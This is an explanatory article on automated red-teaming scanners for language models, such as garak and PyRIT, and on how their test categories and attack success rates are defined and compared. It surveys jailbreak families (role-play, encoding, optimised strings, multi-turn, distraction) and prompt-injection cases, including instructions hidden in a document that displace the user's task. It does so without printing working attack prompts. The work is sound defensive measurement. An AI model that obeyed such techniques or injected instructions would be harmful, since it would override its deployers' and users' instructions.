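# Test categories in automated red-teaming of language models, and how their coverage is compared

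## How an automated scanner tests a language model

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes an answer to a written prompt. Its developers also train it to decline certain requests and to follow the instructions of whoever deploys it, but this training sometimes fails. Red-teaming, a term that came from the military by way of computer security, means attacking a system to find its weak points. With language models, it usually means conversing with the model to try to bring out behaviour that its developers do not want.

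A skilled person can test a language model by hand, but the work is slow and the model may change soon afterwards. A scanner automates the repetitive part by sending test prompts to the model and judging its answers. The target can be a bare model or an application built on one, with its own instructions, filters and tools. After a run, the scanner reports its results by category. One category may be jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to make a model do what its safety training or instructions forbid. Others may cover hate speech, social bias, leaked data or insecure code.

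Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, examined four open-source scanners and found that all four share the same basic design. Each test suite consists of probes paired with detectors. A probe is a set of prompts, or a way of generating them, that targets one weakness. The detector, which some tools call an evaluator, a scorer or a judge, checks whether an answer shows the failure that the probe targets.

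### The main tools

Five scanners come up repeatedly in this field, and their makers had rather different jobs in mind.

The chip maker NVIDIA maintains garak, a scanner that tries many attacks on a language model and lists the ones that succeed. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled it on Nmap, a program that security staff use to find which machines and services a network exposes. Version 0.18.0 of garak has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*.

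Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors develop PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool. Microsoft (2024) released it for security professionals and machine-learning engineers. It is mainly a toolkit for building tests, and users can combine its prompt collections, converters that rewrite prompts, attacks and scorers. It now also has a command-line scanner for repeatable runs.

Giskard is made by a company of the same name that works on responsible AI. Its scanner tailors the tests to one application. The user describes what the application is for, and language models write requirements and prompts from that description.

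Meta built CyberSecEval mainly for models that write code. It tests whether a model produces insecure code and whether it will help with malicious code.

Promptfoo is a tool developed by a start-up of the same name. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), users write test cases and model connections into a configuration file, and the tool then runs adversarial prompts against the model. Brokman and colleagues write that it is used mainly early in development, and later for monitoring.

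### One test from start to finish

In garak, for example, the user names a target and can choose which probes to run; otherwise, garak runs them all. The harness, the component that manages the run, loads each probe and looks up the detectors it specifies, which can include one primary detector and any number of extra ones. Each probe tests for a single kind of vulnerability and sometimes sends thousands of prompts, according to garak's *Vulnerability probes*. An optional component can alter the prompts before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing or translating them.

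The scanner sends each prompt to the target several times, five by default. A single try is not very informative because language models choose their words partly at random, and the same prompt may get a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the second. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team writes that one reason to automate is that testing at scale helps to estimate how likely a particular failure is.

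The detector then scores every answer from 0.0 (failure absent) to 1.0 (failure present). According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, garak counts a score of 0.5 or more as a hit by default. Garak uses the word "evaluator" for this cut-off step, while Brokman and colleagues use it for the detector. The scanner logs the prompts, answers and verdicts so that someone else can check them.

garak's *Reading the results* describes a July 2023 run in which one profanity probe collected 20 answers from GPT-2, an early and by now very weak model. Several keyword detectors then searched those same answers, each for a different family of offensive words. The detector for insults that refer to animals found nothing, so GPT-2 passed with 20 out of 20. The detector for insults about mental disability flagged three answers, and garak printed a failure rate of 15%. Each line in a garak report is the result of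 a probe paired with a detector, so the probe's name alone doesn't show what was measured.

### Fixed prompts and prompts that a model writes during the test

The simplest probe is a list of prompts, often from a published research dataset. CyberSecEval has a version that gives the model the ten lines before a known piece of insecure code and checks whether the model goes on to write the insecure part. Every target gets the same prompts, so runs are easy to repeat and compare.

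The drawback of a list is that it becomes less useful over time. Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers have used one well-known public collection of red-teaming conversations to train failures out of their models, so a target may already have seen those conversations as examples of what to avoid. A good result on an old public list may therefore reflect familiarity with the list. They also concede that a set plan covers only a limited part of what a user could type.

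Instead of using a fixed list of prompts, a scanner can give a second language model a goal and have it write prompts during the test. A list that a model wrote beforehand still counts as fixed. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, the attacking model converses with the target while another model grades each answer and decides whether to continue. The conversation ends when the attack succeeds or reaches a stopping condition. The garak team built a smaller attacker by training GPT-2 on conversations in which earlier models had failed. It drew toxic text from all seven models tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. Today's models are far more advanced, so these figures offer little beyond evidence that the method works.

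Live attacks adapt to the target, but this makes scores harder to compare. Two targets no longer face the same prompts, so one may score lower because it is safer or only because the attacking model happened to write weaker prompts. The score also depends on the attacker's ability, so switching to a stronger attacking model can raise the score of an unchanged target.

### Detectors that match strings and detectors that are models

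A string-matching detector searches the answer for particular words or patterns. For one family of role-play jailbreaks, garak searches for a marker that appears when the model has taken on the role. This takes little compute, gives the same verdict every time, and lets a user see exactly why an answer failed. But it finds only what someone thought to list, and garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that a successful attack without the expected marker goes uncounted. Some checks of this type are more reliable. For example, to check whether a software package recommended by a model exists, garak looks it up in the public package index.

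Other detectors are themselves models. Some are classifiers trained to recognise one kind of output, such as toxic language. Others are general chat models with grading instructions, and their verdicts depend heavily on how those instructions are worded. For example, one judge in garak counts a hit whenever the target does not refuse, while another counts a hit only if the answer contains harmful content that addresses the request. If a target replies "Sure" and follows it with something vague and harmless, the first judge should record a successful attack and the second should record none. Either verdict could appear in a row headed "jailbreak". Both designs also make plain mistakes, with error rates that reached 37% for one scanner in tests by Brokman and colleagues.

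### From verdicts to an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that a detector counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour:

attack success rate = (answers that the detector counts as hits) ÷ (answers that the detector could score)

If a probe has four prompts and the target generates five answers to each, it produces 20 answers in total. If the detector flags three of them, the attack success rate is 3/20, or 15%.

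That figure hides how the three hits fall. In garak's *Reporting* the developers argue that it understates the danger, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. They therefore also report hit@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts on a prompt succeeds, averaged over the prompts. For a prompt with n answers, of which c are hits, the standard estimate is

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

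where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. Applied to the four prompts above, it separates two cases that the plain rate treats as equal:

| Hits per prompt, out of 5 answers each | Attack success rate | hit@2 | hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 15% | 30% | 75% |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 15% | 22.5% | 25% |

In the first case, a patient attacker can succeed with three of the four prompts. In the second, one prompt is a serious problem and the other three never worked.

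The attack success rate also depends on what counts as one attack. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a cloud service that runs on PyRIT, defines the rate as successful attacks divided by total attacks. If an attack is a whole conversation, ten messages to the target may add only one to the total, while ten single prompts answered separately would add ten. The same 15% rate from two tools can therefore measure different things.

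A category usually contains several probes, so its score depends on how the scanner combines their results. If one probe yields 3 hits in 20 answers (15%) and another yields 4 in 200 (2%), pooling the answers gives 7/220, or about 3%, while averaging the two rates gives 8.5%. garak pools when it breaks results down by the behaviour that a test tries to elicit, and it counts an answer twice if two detectors have scored it. For the grades in its summary report, it uses the worst result so that many passes do not hide one bad failure.

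A rate based on few answers is also less reliable. By default, garak adds a 95% confidence interval to the rate only when at least 30 answers have been scored, so the probe with 20 answers would get none. The interval accounts for a detector's error rates if the developers have measured them. Otherwise, the calculation assumes that the detector makes no errors.

### What the categories are for

People use categories to choose tests. NVIDIA tags each garak probe with the risks and techniques it covers, using labels from several outside schemes. These include the EU AI Act and the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications, a list of security risks from a non-profit foundation. A user can run only the probes with a given tag.

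The scanner's report groups results under the same labels. Derczynski and colleagues note that grouping the same results differently changes the top-level figures and where the failures are concentrated. They advise choosing a grouping scheme that suits the target's context. Scanners also use different lists of categories, so a heading in one tool's report may have no counterpart in another's.

A third use is comparing models, but garak's *FAQ* warns that scores from different probes are not on a common scale. If attacks succeed 30% of the time on a jailbreak probe and 10% on a hate-speech probe, that does not make the target three times weaker against jailbreaks, since the jailbreak prompts may be harder to withstand. Comparing two targets on the same probe and detector makes more sense. According to garak's *Calibration*, the team runs the probes on a set of recent models and calculates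 the mean and standard deviation of their pass rates (one minus the attack success rate). A new target then gets a Z-score, its distance from that mean in standard deviations. If the mean is 70%, the standard deviation 10 points and the target's pass rate 80%, the Z-score is +1. A target can have a good Z-score and still have a low pass rate if every model in the set does badly.

In 2024 Derczynski and colleagues called it pointless to treat garak results as a benchmark, because each user configures the runs differently and a failure that matters in one setting may not matter in another. Even so, the developers have since added Z-scores and a single overall grade from 1.0 to 5.0. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* restricts comparisons to runs with the same version and configuration, and calls relying on the grade in place of the full report a security risk, "without exceptions".

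Organisations also use categories to claim that they have tested for a risk. Microsoft offers its scorecard of techniques and risk categories to help decide whether a system is ready for deployment, but recommends that people review the results because the models that grade the answers can raise false alarms. A row that reads "hateful and unfair content, 2%" covers only certain prompts, a certain detector and the system as it was on the day of the test, but it can easily become a claim that the system has been tested for hate speech and did well.

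What counts as a failure also depends on the target. Derczynski and colleagues even write that without a policy for the model there is no failure mode. If a novelist's writing aid and a children's homework helper produce the same violent scene, perhaps only the homework helper has failed. Anyone who picks the categories for a scan or receives its report therefore has to decide whether the tests cover the failures that matter for that target. The row names in the report aren't enough to decide this, so they need to look at the prompts and detectors behind each row. Because a report has no row for a risk that nobody wrote a probe for, they also need a list of possible harms drawn up independently of the scanner.

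## Separating how a request is made from what it asks for

Anyone who designs a set of test categories has to decide early whether a category names a technique, an intent, or a pairing of the two. A technique is the way someone puts a request to the model, such as role-play or an encoded form. An intent is the behaviour the test tries to elicit, such as hate speech. If a list includes both "role-play" and "hate speech", a prompt that uses role-play to elicit hate speech belongs under both. Whoever labels the prompt then has to choose between them if each prompt can have only one category.

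MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, keeps the two apart in its jailbreak test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call them hazards and attacks. A hazard is the harmful outcome and an attack is the mechanism for getting it, so testers can try any attack on any hazard. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put much the same idea in symbols. They start from a base harmful prompt P, for example a plain request for malicious code, and treat a jailbreak as a transformation τ that turns it into a new prompt:

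P′ = τ(P)

P carries the intent and τ is the technique. The scheme also covers direct requests, in which τ leaves P unchanged.

### How garak's module list mixes them

garak groups its probes into modules, and the names of the modules follow several different principles. These five come from NVIDIA's *probe reference*:

| Module | Source of the name | What its probes try to get |
|---|---|---|
| grandma | A role-play technique | Ethnic slurs, instructions for harmful items, software product keys |
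| encoding | A family of techniques | Text that the prompt contains in encoded form |
| malwaregen | A kind of content | Malicious code, or parts of it |
| donotanswer | A research dataset | Five groups of answers, such as misinformation and help with malicious uses |
| realtoxicityprompts | A research dataset | Insults, threats, profanity and other toxic text |

Someone who wants to know whether a target produces ethnic slurs has to check several modules. The role-play module has a probe for them, as does a module of mostly direct questions, and a third module gives the model part of a slur to complete. The dataset module donotanswer also has a probe for hateful and discriminatory answers. NVIDIA describes the role-play module as an example of jailbreaks and the module of direct questions as an example of harmful content. If a report used those two groups as its rows, a slur obtained through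 role-play would be counted under jailbreaks but not under harmful content.

garak's developers know about the problem. *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to name modules after the technique where possible and to keep the goal of the attack out of the name. For example, a probe that swaps characters to get violent content should be called something like swap.Character, and "violence" would suit a detector better. The rule is harder to apply to malwaregen because its probes mostly just request the code, which leaves no technique to name and makes the content the obvious choice.

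### Context-Aware Scanning

garak now has a feature that records technique and intent separately. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes it as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026.

The intents come from a list called the trait typology, where a trait is something a model might do. The first letter of each trait's code gives its branch: chat (C), tasks (T), meta (M) or safety (S). The next three digits give the category, and an optional suffix gives a specific behaviour within it. For example, S005 is toxicity, and S005hate is the use of hate speech. A user who selects S003, illegal behaviour, gets all five behaviours under it, including S003productkeys, giving out software product keys. The developers chose traits that appear in the literature on attacks or that people working on alignment have discussed, and they do not intend the list to be exhaustive.

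Some of the intents do not involve harmful content. For example, the guide for probe writers uses the code T009ignore for probes that try to make a model disregard its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys it. Many of garak's jailbreak probes have this goal. A hit on one of them shows that the model disregarded its instructions, but testers still have to find out what it will do next.

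An ordinary probe has a fixed intent, which its author sets. For example, garak's role-play module has one probe for eliciting slurs and another for eliciting harmful items. The same module includes GrandmaIntent, a probe with no fixed intent. The user chooses the intents when starting the run, and the probe applies the same role-play to each. If the user chooses none, the probe uses every intent in the safety branch. garak labels each attempt with its intent and applies the detectors assigned to that intent, because a slur detector would not detect a product key.

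Detectors are also the main limit on the feature. The developers write that they did not have complete tests for every trait at launch, because that takes many detectors and each one needs validating. A setting controls whether a run includes intents that have no detector. If a user filters intents and none remain, the probe sends no prompts and the run continues as normal, so a completed run does not prove that garak tried the technique.

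The results go into a matrix of techniques against intents. Each cell gives a pass rate (higher is better), the number of evaluations behind it, and the number of answers that garak could not score. If garak could not score any of the answers, it leaves the pass rate empty so that the test does not look like a pass.

The matrix's rows come from technique labels. GrandmaIntent has two labels, one for role-play and one for asking for examples, so the same answers should appear in both rows. The documentation describes the matrix as drawing on probes that take their intents at run time, so the fixed slur probe would not contribute. The cell for role-play and hate speech could therefore be missing even though the same report has a result for that combination.

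This separation saves a lot of work for organisations with their own rules. The software company Red Hat has built a risk assessment on garak's intents, but it is still a preview feature and Red Hat advises against using it in production. According to Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, it comes with eight harm categories, and users can add more by describing them in ordinary language. A bank might add questions about executives' pay, or requests for investment advice. A language model writes test prompts for the new category, and the existing techniques then run on those prompts, so nobody has to design a new attack for the bank.

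### Testing with no attack first

A jailbreak result is hard to interpret without knowing how the target responds to a plain request. If the target produces the behaviour when simply asked, an attack that also produces it has not bypassed any restriction. One idea in garak is therefore to test each behaviour with no technique applied. The result is called the model's policy, meaning what the model is observed to allow, which may differ from what its developer's written rules allow. Users can also record the policy they expect, marking each behaviour as allowed, disallowed or undecided, and compare it with the observed one.

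The size of the possible error is visible in the MLCommons results. Maple and colleagues selected 264 plain prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and tested eight models on them. They then tested the same models on versions of those prompts altered by known jailbreaks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark reports the difference as a resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-answer rate on plain prompts − safe-answer rate under attack

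The difference here is 88.92% − 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points. Someone who saw only the second test might attribute the whole 18.65% to jailbreaks, although plain prompts had already produced a rate of 11.08%. The two problems also need different remedies, since hardening a model against role-play will do little to stop a user who gets the same answer by asking directly.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain prompts, so attack results alone would make them look safer than they are on plain prompts. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The models may be robust to the attacks, they may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the detectors may have erred. The models may also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. Such a model could refuse a harmless request in unusual wording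 and still answer a harmful one in plain wording.

Other researchers make the direct request its own category. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), which describes a method for generating varied attacks automatically, adds "Straightforward Request" to an earlier list of attack styles. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts conversations from a red-teaming challenge and has a "No Technique" category for participants who just asked. Participants who used a technique succeeded considerably more often than those who just asked. This is weaker evidence of the techniques' effect than the MLCommons comparison, because the MLCommons team tested the same requests with and without an attack, while challenge participants may have saved their techniques for requests they expected a model to refuse.

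Results can be misread even when a baseline is run. Red Hat first sends each prompt unmodified, then tries attack techniques in sequence, applying each one only to the prompts that the target has refused so far. Its headline attack success rate counts a prompt as unsafe if the target complied at any stage, including the baseline. If the target complies with 30 of 100 unmodified prompts and attacks succeed on 14 of the other 70, the headline rate is 44%, but the attacks overcame only 20% of the refusals. The rates for individual techniques are also hard to compare, because later techniques are tried only on prompts that the target refused at every earlier stage.

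### What the full grid finds and what it costs

Once technique and intent are separate, the possible tests form a grid. Six techniques and five intents give 30 combinations. With 10 prompts for each combination and five answers to each prompt, the scanner has 30 × 10 × 5 = 1,500 answers to score. A baseline adds a row with one cell for each intent, which means 250 more answers.

Testing each technique on only one intent takes far fewer answers, 6 × 10 × 5 = 300. A list of probes with fixed intents tends towards this design even if nobody planned it. The table below gives invented attack success rates for one target, with 50 answers per cell. The smaller design would test only the bold cells.

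| Technique | Hate speech | Malicious code | Harmful items | Product keys | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 2% | 0% | 30% | 4% |
| Role-play | **2%** | 4% | 2% | 64% | 6% |
| Encoding | 2% | **4%** | 2% | 30% | 4% |
| Translation | 38% | 2% | **2%** | 32% | 6% |
| Fictional setting | 4% | 6% | 4% | **34%** | 8% |
| Distraction | 2% | 4% | 2% | 32% | **6%** |
| Several turns | **4%** | 42% | 6% | 36% | 10% |

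The fictional setting may have had no effect, even though its 34% is the only apparent weakness in the bold cells. The target gives out product keys 30% of the time with no attack, a difference of two answers in 50. Testing only the bold cells also misses the three real problems: role-play for product keys, translation for hate speech, and a conversation over several turns for malicious code. The target easily passed the one test of each of these techniques, as well as the one test each for hate speech and malicious code.

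Testing all six techniques on the same intent would rank them more fairly and require no more resources. However, if that intent were hate speech, the tester would find the problem with translation but miss the other two.

The bold figures cannot rank the techniques either, because they come from different requests, as do scores from different garak probes. Chouldechova and colleagues trace the problem to what each rate estimates, so collecting more answers would make the 2% for role-play and the 34% for fictional settings more precise without making them comparable. In the column where both techniques are applied to the same request, role-play does far better than the fictional setting.

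Only testing can establish how often real targets have such isolated weak spots. If every technique raised the failure rate by the same amount for every intent, a baseline and one column would be enough to predict the rest of the grid, and testing all of it would be unnecessary. In the MLCommons results, however, the increases differed between hazards. Maple and colleagues found the largest increases under attack for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and some hazards that rarely produced unsafe answers at baseline did so more often under attack. A low baseline for an intent is therefore a poor reason to skip the attacks on it.

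Even 1,500 answers may be too few. garak recommends at least 30 prompts for a probe, and applying that to every cell would bring the total to 4,500 answers. Expanding the original grid also increases the total, by 250 answers for a seventh technique or 300 for a sixth intent. A tester with a small budget might run the baseline for every intent, then fill in the cells that matter most for the target and leave the others visibly blank.

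### What a tag to an outside scheme proves

Many organisations want results under headings that their customers or regulators already know. garak's tags serve this purpose. Besides the OWASP Top 10 and the EU AI Act, they draw on AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, which sorts failures under security, ethics and performance. The role-play module shows how much the tags depend on the intent:

| Probe | Intent | AVID | OWASP | EU AI Act |
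|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrandmaIntent | Chosen at run time | None | None | Adversarial robustness |
| Slurs | Hate speech | A security code | None | Adversarial robustness, discrimination (two tags) |
| Substances | Harmful items | None | None | Adversarial robustness |
| Win10 | Product keys | A security code | LLM06 | Adversarial robustness |

All four probes have the robustness tag, which fits the technique. The discrimination tags fit only the request for slurs. When GrandmaIntent runs with hate speech as its intent, it tests the same thing as the Slurs probe, but its tags don't change. A report grouped by the EU AI Act would leave those results out of the discrimination rows.

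A tag shows that a developer thought the probe relevant to an entry in the scheme. Tags help users find tests, but developers don't always tag similar tests alike. In garak, the probe that asks directly for a slur has two AVID ethics codes, one of which AVID defines as toxicity. The role-play probe for slurs has only a security code. A user who selects tests by the ethics codes would get the first probe and miss the second.

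A tag also doesn't show how much testing was done. The direct slur probe has six tags but only one prompt, which the model answers five times by default, so the result under each of those six headings could rest on a single question. The probes for quack medicine and sexual content also have one prompt each, with five and four tags respectively.

Tags can also go out of date. OWASP's LLM06 meant disclosure of sensitive information in the 2023 edition, but in the 2025 edition it means giving a model too much freedom to act. garak's tag has no year, so the reader has to work out which edition it refers to. Giskard's *What the Scan Looks For* avoids this problem by including the edition in its OWASP tags.

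Passing the tests under a tag does not prove compliance either. The EU AI Act imposes duties that prompts cannot test, such as keeping technical documentation. Giskard tells users that its scan is not an audit or a compliance certificate.

### When a short mixed list is enough

A list that mixes intents and techniques is often a sensible choice, despite its faults. Giskard groups its vulnerability scan under three threat types: harmful content, unauthorised advice and prompt injection. The first two are intents and the third is a technique. Giskard puts multi-turn jailbreaks under harmful content, so that category combines them with direct requests.

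The list takes little work to run because nobody has to fill a grid, and most readers will recognise the headings. It can also help a team decide what to fix. Giskard gives the example of 47 failures that are mostly prompt injection, where a team can start on one defence before reading all 47 answers. For a small team about to release its first chatbot, that may be more useful than a matrix with 30 cells and a few answers in each.

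Some failures don't need separate labels for how the request is made and what it asks for. If a bank's support assistant gives investment advice, it creates a liability for the bank even if the advice is accurate and the customer asked in good faith. Garak's test of whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist doesn't need both labels either, because an ordinary coding question is enough to expose the failure. Adding six techniques would mostly make the test more expensive.

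The short list makes gaps easy to overlook. Giskard divides a limited number of tests among its generators at random, so a threat type can get no tests when the limit is low, and the company warns that the empty group looks identical to one that passed. Giskard adds no extra tags to two built-in datasets, one of which is based on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, so any of their tests without a threat type in the original data go into an unnamed group.

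A team can keep the short list for its summary and still record technique and intent for every prompt. Giskard partly does this by tagging tests with the form of the attack, such as whether it takes several turns, and users can group results by any tag type. Adding the extra label is easy when someone writes the prompt but much harder for thousands of old results, especially if their only heading is "jailbreak".

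## Defining jailbreak and distraction categories

A grid of techniques against intents needs a list of techniques, and the published lists differ. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label schemes, which contain 1,488 categories in total. Some of these categories are different names for the same attack, but the lists also use different criteria for what counts as a separate attack.

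Five families of jailbreak come up often, and NVIDIA lists garak probes for all of them. Role-play prompts ask the model to answer as a character or inside an invented scene, where its usual rules supposedly don't apply. Encoding and rewording change a request's form but keep its meaning, for example by putting it into a cipher, another language or the past tense. For machine-optimised text, a program searches for a string of characters, often gibberish to a person, that makes a refusal less likely. In a fourth family, an attacking model writes the prompts and refines them during the test. Multi-turn attacks start with harmless messages and approach the forbidden request step by step.

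These families overlap because "role-play" describes what the text looks like, "machine-optimised" describes where it came from, and "multi-turn" describes how it is spread over a conversation. If an attacking model writes a role-play scene and develops it over ten messages, that attack belongs to three of the five families.

### Form, origin and cause

Most lists of techniques classify them by the surface form of the prompt, how it was produced, or why safety training fails to stop it. The table classifies the same four examples in each of these ways.

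| Example | Surface form | Origin | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes a role-play scene | Role-play | By hand | Competing objectives |
| An attacking model writes a role-play scene | Role-play | Another model | Competing objectives |
| A person encodes a request | Encoding | By hand | Mismatched generalisation |
| A search program finds a meaningless string | Meaningless text | Optimisation | Possibly both |

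A list that groups attacks by origin would separate two role-play prompts from different sources even if they were identical word for word. A prompt has the same effect whoever wrote it, so results grouped by origin reveal little about what the target model is weak against. Origin is still useful for judging how much effort an attack takes, since anyone can copy a role-play prompt from a website, while some optimisation methods need access to the model's internals.

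The causes in the last column come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt exploits competing objectives when it makes refusing conflict with the first two aims. Mismatched generalisation arises because general training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

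Wei and colleagues tested this account on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now well behind newer models. Attacks worked less often when they removed or reversed the feature they expected to matter. This supports the account, but they could not see how the companies had trained the models, and they described their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the two causes by looking at the domains of language in a model's training data, but still calls the reasons for failure "insufficiently understood".

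Categories based on cause are also a problem for scanners because the cause can change with the target model. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests in one common encoding. GPT-4 could, and it sometimes answered harmful encoded requests that it refused in plain text. The same probe's results reflected a lack of ability in GPT-3.5 Turbo and a gap in safety training in GPT-4, so nobody could have assigned the probe to a cause without knowing which model it would test.

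Damianakis and Psounis offer the most careful division by form, although they cover prompt injection and include jailbreak techniques only where they recur in it. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask which other parts of the text an attacker could change. They arrive at six, each of which becomes a class:

- the instruction itself
- the apparent source of the text
- how legible the text is to inspection
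- the reason given for complying
- the situation in which the model is supposed to act
- the form that the response must take

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. A new class must meet four conditions, including that the attack recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.

An annotator can apply these classes by reading the text, without guessing what the attacker intended. Short rules settle the close cases. For example, giving the model a persona counts under situation, while claiming to be someone important counts under reasons for complying. A language model that labelled prompts under these rules agreed closely with the first author on 300 examples. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The first author helped write the rules, so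 people new to them may agree less.

For most scanners, form is the most practical basis for categories, because a tester can assign the category before choosing a target. Origin can go in a separate field. Causes are more useful after testing, when a developer has to decide what to change in training.

### A taxonomy applied to 1,364 conversations

*Guarding the Guardrails* sorts jailbreaks by mechanism, the main way a prompt gets round safeguards. The researchers based their categories on earlier work and revised them after watching people attack a model. The participants, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, each had a two-hour session with Minerva-7B-instruct, a small model trained on Italian and English text. They worked on nine tasks, such as eliciting gender bias, obtaining harmful information and making the model reveal a hidden word. They produced 1,364 conversations,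 mostly in Italian, averaging about three adversarial messages each. The researchers labelled the conversations by hand.

| Family | What it includes | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Roles, stories, supposed research | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Harmful goals set beside legitimate ones, bans on refusing | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload and attention misalignment | Distracting instructions, split-up requests, very long prompts | 289 | 13.1% |
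| Persuasion | Authority, emotion, urgency, repetition | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Gradual escalation, false premises, examples of compliance | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Misspellings, ciphers, less common languages | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is in an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |

"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training data, but here it means tampering with the conversation. A reader who matches this list to another by name could easily mismatch this category.

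The success rates are a weak guide to which family is most dangerous. Most are close to the overall rate of 13.6% (185 of 1,364 conversations). The researchers assigned 2,457 labels at this level, or about 1.8 per conversation, including the two extra categories for automatic attacks and plain requests. A success that combined role-play and persuasion therefore counts in both rows, even if only one of them caused it. Participants also chose their own techniques, and one task, breaking an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, had a 48% success rate. A family that people used heavily for that task would look more effective than it is. The low rate for encoding is based on 13 successes and may partly reflect a small model's difficulty reading encoded text.

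This taxonomy also classifies some attacks by their origin. The researchers put conversations that relied mainly on strings optimised by a program in a separate category, "automatic attacks", which had the highest success rate, at 12 out of 51. They describe this category as lying on a different dimension from the seven families. But encoding and obfuscation also includes trigger phrases that a program may have found, so a labeller needs a rule for choosing between the two categories.

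The researchers also tested whether the categories help a detector. They gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether each user was attempting one. It recognised 65.9% of them without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. At the level of the seven families, the taxonomy raised its average recall (the share of the researchers' labels that it also found) only from 0.22 to 0.26. This is far below the agreement Damianakis and Psounis report, although the tasks differ. GPT-5 had to pick out the techniques likely to make the model comply in its next answer, while their labeller had to list every technique present and quote the words that showed it. Categories are probably easier to apply when a reader can tie them to particular words than when they require a theory of why the attack worked.

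*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks under a shorter list of five categories: optimisation-based, LLM-assisted (written with the help of another model), obfuscation-based, function- or tool-based, and multi-turn. The first two describe how an attack is produced, and the others describe its form, its use of the model's ability to call tools, and the shape of the conversation. Neither role-play nor persuasion has its own category, and nested fictional scenarios go under obfuscation. An attack that presents an encoded request as a coding task could go under obfuscation or under functions and tools, and Xin and colleagues put it under functions and tools.

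This list suits their study because they needed a varied set of known attacks to run against content filters. They found that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique they tested. But if a scanner used the five headings as the rows of its report, the report would leave out a lot about why attacks succeeded. A tester who saw a high score for "LLM-assisted" would know how the prompts were written but not whether role-play, flattery or a false claim of authority had worked on the target.

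### The line between jailbreak and prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or document, so that the model follows them. Damianakis and Psounis also apply the term to instructions that a user types to override those of the application. They define a jailbreak by its goal, obtaining content that developers trained the model to refuse, and an injection by its method, using untrusted text to override the instructions of the application or the user.

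Some cases are clearly only an injection or only a jailbreak. If a user gets a shop's support assistant to recommend a competitor, the assistant has broken the shop's rules but produced nothing that safety training is meant to prevent. Damianakis and Psounis call this an injection, not a jailbreak. If someone uses role-play to get a slur from a model with no system prompt, that is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override.

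Suppose a user asks a model to translate a document that contains an instruction to write something harmful, and the model obeys the instruction. This is a prompt injection because the instruction arrived in material the model was reading and displaced the user's task. It is also a jailbreak because the model produced content that safety training forbids. NVIDIA's garak has a similar probe, LatentJailbreak, in its latentinjection module. A scanner can handle such cases by recording how the text reached the model separately from what it was meant to elicit.

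A prompt's category can also depend on the target. If a tester adds a system prompt to the bare model, the same role-play prompt may have an instruction to override, which can also make it an injection in the broad sense. Many of garak's jailbreak probes aim to make a model disregard its system prompt, which is closer to what Damianakis and Psounis mean by injection. The same text may therefore need different labels in tests of a bare model and of the finished application.

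### Distraction and the "attention shifting" class

Distraction is a jailbreak technique that places a request among other tasks or text so that the model attends less to its harmful content. An early version of the category is "attention shifting", from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 78 prompts from a website where people shared jailbreaks. Three of them sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight known patterns, then compared results and revised the categories until they agreed. They arrived at ten patterns in three types: pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation.

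Pretending changes the context of a request but keeps its intention, as when a question becomes part of a game. Attention shifting changes both by making the forbidden question part of another task. It includes four patterns: continuing a text, logical reasoning, running a program and translating. None of them requires surrounding the question with unrelated tasks or padding, so the class is a poor match for distraction as defined above.

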